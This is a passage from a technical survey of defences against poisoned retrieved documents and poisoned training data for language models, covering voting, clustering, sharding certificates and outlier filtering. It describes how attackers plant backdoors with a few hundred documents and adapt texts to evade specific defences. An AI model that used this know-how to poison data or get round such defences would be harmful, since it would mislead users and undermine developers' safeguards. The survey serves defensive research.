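With ten documents, r must exceed 1.25Δ if one is poisoned and 5Δ if four are. This condition is hard to meet because the subtraction forces the ten vectors to sum to zero. With one poisoned document, the average honest vector is only a ninth as long as the poisoned one, so the theorem applies only if the poisoned vector is more than 11 times as long as Δ. Ordinary search results probably seldom meet this condition, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

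With one poisoned document in ten, attack success was between 3% and 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks. With Mistral, attack success stayed below 14% for two poisoned documents, but with four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Discarding half of the documents can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

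Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every step of the method and chose poisoned texts to evade particular parts of it. These attacks were only slightly more successful, for instance 11% instead of 8% on HotpotQA. The attackers could not query the encoder, and the researchers leave open how well the method would resist attackers who can. The default encoder is a public model, so an attacker might guess which one an operator uses.

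### Removing passages that are too similar

The methods so far treat agreement as a sign of honesty, but Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, treat very close agreement as a sign of coordination. They examined 900 cases in which an attacker had aimed several poisoned documents at one question. In 896 of them, the poisoned documents were on average closer to each other than to the honest ones.

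GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates. It clusters the rest by similarity, then deletes the most suspicious cluster with at least three members. A cluster is more suspicious if it is large, compact and close to the query. Because this doesn't require an honest majority, it can work when half of the documents are poisoned. Jiao and colleagues gave several defences the same ten documents, with GPT-4o as the generator. The table shows the range of attack success rates across three datasets.

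| Defence | Three poisoned documents | Five poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–32% | 23–40% |
| RobustRAG | 24–30% | 30–37% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% |
| GuardRAG | 0–12% | 0–8% |

ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest group of retrieved documents that are consistent with each other, on the assumption that this group is honest. That assumption fails when five of ten documents are poisoned, and on two of the three datasets the attack succeeded more often than it did without a defence. If the largest group is the attacker's, the method removes honest evidence that might have helped the model. ReliabilityRAG still helped the weaker Llama 2 model, lowering attack success from 77–87% to 30–48%.

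GuardRAG has the opposite weakness. It never deletes a cluster of one or two documents, so it will usually miss the single-document attacks that Zhang and colleagues found so effective. Jiao and colleagues themselves warn that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents.

It can also penalize correct passages for being similar to each other. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, because the method removed the duplicates first. Adding paraphrases instead lowered accuracy to 72%, because they were different enough to avoid removal but similar enough to form a suspicious cluster. Several news reports based on the same press release could have the same effect.

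An attacker can try to make the poisoned documents less alike. Splitting five of them into two distinct groups hardly helped, and the success rate was 6%. A stronger attacker, who could see how the defence responded and choose texts accordingly, succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence. Accuracy under this attack was 64%.

### Splitting documents during retrieval

Pathmanathan and colleagues try to keep poisoned documents out of the context. Their method, RAGPart, cuts each document into N fragments and computes a vector for each. It then averages the vectors within every combination of several fragments, which gives each document many slightly different representations. The retriever lists the top p documents for each combination, and the system keeps the p documents that appear on the most lists. A good document should remain relevant when some of its fragments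 are missing, whereas a poisoned one may rank highly only because of a few fragments.

If a document has five fragments, two of them poisoned, there are ten possible combinations of three fragments, and nine include at least one poisoned fragment. The attacker would corrupt all nine if one poisoned fragment were enough. But averaging weakens the effect of a single poisoned fragment, and if it takes two to corrupt a combination, only three of the ten are corrupt.

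A vote over these lists is still weaker than a vote over answers. When each combination gives one answer, an attacker who controls only a minority of the combinations loses. But each list has room for p documents, so a poisoned document can come second or third on most lists and still be among the p most frequent. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that the usual guarantee holds if p is 1, but a system that retrieves a single document is much less useful.

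They derive a different condition under simplifying assumptions, including that the clean lists all contain the same documents and each list has at most one corrupt entry. With $n_a$ poisoned documents, the share of corrupt combinations must be below $1/(n_a+1)$. In the example, this share is 3/10, which is below 1/3 but not below 1/4, so the condition holds for two poisoned documents but not three.

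RAGPart and a companion method reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents in tests with four retrievers and four kinds of attack. The companion method hides parts of a document to see whether its similarity to the query drops sharply. But neither method can stop a fluent false statement that closely matches the question, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Both therefore work best against documents whose match to the query is artificial, like the rerankers that Yang and colleagues tested.

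### Different attack budgets

The success rates for these defences are hard to compare because the attackers had different budgets.

| Method | Poisoned documents in the main tests | Share of the context | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | 1 of 10 or 1 of 50 | 10% or 2% | 4 of 10 and 20 of 50 |
| PRA-RAG | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 4 of 20 |
| RAGSentinel | 1 of 10 | 10% | 5 of 10 |
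| GuardRAG | Up to 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 |

RAGPart doesn't fit the table because its tests measured whether any poisoned document was retrieved and did not generate answers. Among the other defences, holding attacks to an 8% success rate when five of ten documents are poisoned is more impressive than holding them to 4% when one is, but it doesn't show how that defence would perform against one poisoned document.

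The tests against adaptive attackers also come from the defences' own designers. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the published defences they attacked, so independent attempts would probably find more weaknesses. Combining GuardRAG with a majority method might defend against both coordinated groups and single documents, though the two methods would conflict in how they treat honest sources that closely agree.

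### Weighting sources and limiting votes

A simple vote counts every document equally, even though some may be harder to plant than others. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it harder to reach the top search position than the fiftieth, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting ranking manipulation. A defence can take advantage of this by giving higher-ranked documents more weight. Replacing documents with a total weight of W then changes the winning answer's lead by at most 2W, which may be very little if those documents rank low.

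For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each from the top 50. The model answers from each sample, and the system finds the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other. The chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each rank, so the first document gets about 10% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.06%.

If malicious documents have a total weight of η, a sample of two is clean with probability $(1-\eta)^2$, so more than half of the samples will be clean on average as long as η is below about 29%. The top three documents weigh 27%, so an attacker needs the top four to exceed the limit. The 38 lowest-ranked documents weigh 28%, so an attacker working from the bottom needs 39. An equal vote over 50 documents would tie if 25 were malicious, whatever their rank. Weighting therefore makes the defence much stronger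 against low-ranked documents but much weaker against high-ranked ones.

Experiments with Mistral on RealtimeQA show the same contrast. The malicious document was among those finally selected for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last out of 50, and for 61.4% when it ranked first, even though a weight of 10% should have kept it out of most samples. One likely reason is that the system drops irrelevant documents, which increases the malicious document's share of the remaining weight. A sample containing a malicious document can also still lead to the right answer, in which case the system has no basis for rejecting the sample.

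The researchers also designed an attack whose answers were less likely to be flagged as contradictions. At the top rank, it raised the selection rate to 72.4%, but accuracy did not fall (57.8%, compared with 55.2% under the ordinary attack). The wording that evaded the checker was also less effective at misleading the model. The researchers tried no other adaptive attacks and call for a wider range.

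None of the methods above limits votes per publisher, which would address copies more directly. If each publisher had one vote, ten articles on one site would count no more than one, and an attacker would need ten separate sites to get ten votes. The limit would also have to apply to owners and original sources, which a web address doesn't reveal. Otherwise, a network such as Pravda, with about 150 websites, could cast 150 votes, and six honest newspapers that reprint one agency report would still have six.

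Rank and reputation can also be manipulated. Poisoned texts often reach the top of the results because similarity to the query does not measure reliability. Even Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, so the ranks in their experiments were not a pure measure of a source's standing. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes poisoned documents that include signs of authority and a self-contained chain of evidence.

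An attacker may also exploit a respected site's reputation by posting there. Many such sites publish posts from strangers, and the researchers in Southern's report got an invented concept into AI answers by posting on sites that AI search tools often cite. Weighting evidence by site would have given those posts the same weight as the site's best articles. Weights based on individual authors or a page's history might be harder to exploit, but they would reduce the influence of new and little-known honest sources, even on obscure subjects where those may be the only ones.

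## Can robust aggregation protect training as well?

Voting can also protect training if the votes come from models trained on separate parts of the data. A poisoned example then corrupts only the models that trained on it, and the others can outvote them.

### One model per shard

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate. Their method has three steps:

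1. A fixed rule divides the training set into S parts, called shards. The rule depends only on an example's own content, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, with a fixed random seed.
3. All S models vote on each input, and the most common answer wins.

An example that an attacker inserts lands in one shard and affects one model. At worst, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two votes. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, then r insertions can't change the answer as long as

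$$v_1 - v_2 > 2r .$$

Suppose eleven models vote 9–2. Three insertions can bring the vote to 6–5, and a fourth can reverse it. Deleting an example counts as one change, just as inserting one does, but rewriting an example counts as two because the new version may fall into a different shard. The certificate for retrieved passages has no factor of two because it counts only the remaining honest passages, whereas $v_1$ here includes the models the attacker may corrupt.

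The proof holds even if a single example completely controls the model trained on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data. An operator doesn't need to know the trigger, because if one answer leads by more than 2r votes among the models in use, poisoned or not, r inserted examples can't have decided the result.

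Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than about S/2 changes. A larger S raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi tested the trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were certified and correctly classified.

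| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | – |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

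The best certificate is about 0.8% of the training set for digits but only 0.02% for photographs, which are harder to learn from few examples. When the attacker could change only labels, all the models could share features learned from the unlabelled images, and the results were much better. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models withstood 392 label changes with an accuracy of 89%.

The certificate assumes that every corrupted model would otherwise have voted for the leader. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) avoids this assumption by cutting the data into S × d pieces and giving each piece to d of S × d models. Each model still trains on 1/S of the data, but a poisoned example now reaches d models, and the defender can check how those models vote.

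If d is 10, one poisoned example shrinks the gap by 20 votes under the original assumption. But suppose six of the ten models vote for the leader, three for the runner-up and one for something else. Corrupting the first six shrinks the gap by two votes each, corrupting the last shrinks it by one, and the other three already vote as the attacker wants, so the total is only 13. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the share of images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but it took 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points.

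### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a limit that no defence can beat by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), by the same three researchers, Wang, Levine and Feizi, proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer an input correctly, any defence trained on N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With N/n poisoned examples in the data, a random sample of n contains one on average, so even the smallest useful sample is usually contaminated.

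Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. Splitting N training examples into shards of n gives N/n models, and the vote stays correct if poisoning corrupts no more than a fixed share of them. A learner that needs less data gives a stronger defence because smaller shards allow more models. Adding altered copies of the training images doubled the number of changes the defence was certified to withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without reducing accuracy.

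They proved the conjecture only for some simple tasks, and it assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as insert them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture can overestimate attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy.

One of the proved cases is memorizing m unrelated, equally common facts. A learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen a given fact, so with N training examples, the tolerable number of poisoned examples is on the order of N/m, which is how often each fact appears. If a million examples cover 50,000 facts, each fact appears about 20 times, and no defence, including voting, can protect one of them against an attacker who changes many more than 20 examples.

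Fine-tuning should be easier to protect than pretraining, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples.

### Certificates for generated text

When several language models generate an answer by voting on each token, the certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens haven't changed. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore certify each token in turn and use the smallest certificate for the whole answer. They can also have the models vote on whole phrases, which is faster but splits the vote when models word the same thing differently.

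They also calculate how many changes it takes to produce a particular output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and none for "Sure". An attacker who corrupts three of the "Sorry" models can make "I" win 11–9. To make "Sure" win, the attacker needs to corrupt eight models, six that voted for "Sorry" and two that voted for "I", which leaves 8 votes for "Sure" and 6 for each of the others.

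In Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment, an agent had to pick the right one of 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to make the agent call a different tool. The models' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers cut the 150 seconds to about a sixth, but it also lowered the guaranteed minimum to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

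Certificates for open-ended replies were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on shards of a dataset of human preferences between answers. With one changed example, they could guarantee the first token of the reply for 86–95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changed examples, the range fell to 10–46%, and the guaranteed part of the reply averaged half a token or less. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised the range for nine changes to 42–62%.

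The defence did better against an actual attack than these certificates suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover, to get a chosen name, such as Tesla, into the model's answers. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in at most 6% against the vote.

Splitting the data leaves about 10% of each shard poisoned but cuts the number of poisoned examples per model to a twentieth, so the result fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. Voting alone could also explain the result. If each model mentions the name in fewer than half of its answers, and not always in the same place, the name will seldom win a vote.

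### Certified and measured thresholds

Certifying an answer against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining requires a gap of more than 500 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of their largest training set among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one it would replace. A developer could train larger models on the same shards, but each would still be trained on only 0.2% of the text, and every answer would require running all of them.

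The proof is so demanding because it assumes that one document can capture a model, whereas in the experiments 100 documents were too few. If each of ten models also took about 250 documents to capture, an attacker who could choose which shards the documents went into would need about 1,500 (6 × 250) to capture a majority.

| Defence | Poisoned documents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 250 are enough | Measured |
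| Ten models, unanimous without poison | 4 can't change the answer | Proved |
| 501 models, unanimous without poison | 250 can't change the answer | Proved |
| Ten models | About 1,500 needed | Untested extrapolation |

The extrapolation has some support, because each of the ten shards would contain 26 billion tokens, which is within the range of training-set sizes that Souly and colleagues tested. But the true threshold could be just above 100 documents, so six shards might need little more than 600, and other backdoors might take fewer still. If the attacker couldn't predict which shard a document would land in, the documents would spread evenly, and the attacker would need about 2,500 for six shards to receive roughly 250 each.

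The result of the vote also depends on what output the attacker wants. Six poisoned models that all write the same command would outvote the four clean ones, but if each writes different random tokens, the clean models might still win because the poisoned models' outputs wouldn't match.

For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples a defense can provably withstand is closer to the number that attacks have needed. Ghitu and Wicker certify robustness to 249 poisoned examples, more than the 50 to 90 that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the models and tasks differ. However, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models in the vote start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would reach all of them.

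Newer certificates haven't been scaled up to large language models. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains each model on a random sample of the data and adds random noise to the examples, using 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The noise helps when the attacker can change each image only slightly, a restriction that doesn't apply to an attacker who writes whole documents. On MNIST, doubling the permitted change removed nearly all of the noise's advantage over sampling alone.

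### Robust averages inside training

A developer who wants only one model can try to make the averaging in each training step robust. Normally, each step follows the mean of the examples' gradients, which a single extreme gradient can shift without limit. Trimming the most extreme gradients before averaging limits this shift. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025) prove in *LARP* that a similar filter, which keeps only values near the middle of a dataset, limits the error of a family of estimators of a single number. The result holds as long as the contaminated share is below a threshold that depends on the clean distribution and is always less than one half.

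A gradient has one coordinate for each model weight, and small errors add up across them. For normally distributed data, 1% contamination moves the median by about 0.013 standard deviations, and an attacker can cause that shift in every coordinate at once. Across a million coordinates, the combined shift is 0.013 × √1,000,000, or about 13 standard deviations.

Spectral filtering avoids this growth by looking at the spread of the data in every direction, including directions that combine many coordinates. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at distance a from the clean mean in some direction. The poison shifts the mean by s = εa and adds about εa² to the variance in that direction, so

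$$\text{added variance} \approx \frac{s^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

If the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, 1% poison that shifts the mean by 0.5 adds a variance of 25, which is easy to notice. A shift of 0.1 adds a variance of only 1. A poisoned fraction ε can therefore hide a shift on the order of √ε, whatever the number of dimensions.

SEVER, a method that Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, applies this test to gradients. It trains a model, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie farthest out in that direction, and repeats. In theory, such filters can tolerate a constant share of poison, below one half, that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about the clean data, as Levine and Feizi note, and the number of examples has to grow with the dimension. With fewer documents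 than weights, the gradients don't vary at all in most directions, so a developer can't estimate the spread there.

A more basic problem is that the average gradient over the whole dataset can be almost exactly right while the model's response to a rare trigger is completely wrong. The 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the largest model's training set. At that ε, the poison would have to lie about 790 standard deviations from the clean mean to add a variance of 1. It can install a backdoor while staying much closer than that, because clean text without the trigger does nothing to counteract it.

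A stricter filter would discard a lot of honest text. Removing the most unusual 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would delete 260 million. Even if that included all 420,000 poisoned tokens, more than 99.8% of the deleted text would be honest. Some of it would be the only source for a rare fact, a small language or an unusual programming problem, because statistics alone cannot distinguish such text from text that contains a rare trigger.

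A provider who filters a public dataset once for all users faces another trade-off. Minchev and colleagues construct a case in which some learner could do well after filtering, but every possible filter leaves another learner with a large error. Outlier tests can also miss the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried 11 defences that inspect or rewrite the data, and none reliably removed the poison. However, most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, so the outlier tests had no clean examples for comparison.

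### Filtering and further training at scale

Ordinary data cleaning already removes a lot of poison, mostly by accident. When Graf and colleagues planted comments in saved web pages, 28.8% of the pages passed the format and length rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those remaining passed the quality filter. Only 5.5% of the pages survived all three steps, so an attacker would need about 18 times as many comments as without the filters. This is more than the sixfold increase extrapolated for ten models, and filtering requires no extra models.

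But most of the loss came from the pages themselves rather than the poisoned comments, since pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. An attacker can run the same public filters in advance and choose pages that pass. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because deduplication compares whole pages and the same comment can appear on many different ones.

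Further clean training also weakens the effects of poisoned data. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in company preferences in the smallest model and less than 15% in a model eleven times as large. Developers do this training anyway, so it takes little extra work. It weakens backdoors less reliably.

Provenance checks limit what an outsider can insert. The hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended stop someone from replacing an image after a dataset's release, but they don't reveal whether the original was already poisoned. Provenance could also strengthen voting. If the sharding rule assigned all documents from one website to the same shard, 250 poisoned pages on one site would affect only one model, and the certificate would hold up to a certain number of poisoned websites instead of documents. This would help less against an attacker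 who posts comments on many sites or owns many domains.

Developers can also test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it. The test can give false reassurance, because some of the backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning* hardly formed until the researchers mixed in clean data.

A developer who has found some of the inputs that set off a backdoor may be able to work out the rest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors set off by any input that satisfies a rule. Many different inputs satisfy it, so blocking known triggers one at a time doesn't help. If the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training run that installs it is also a method for learning it. A defender with the same training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the process. For the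 same reason, the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, and both stayed at chance when it depended on a key designed to be hard to learn. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to collect when the trigger almost never appears in ordinary use.
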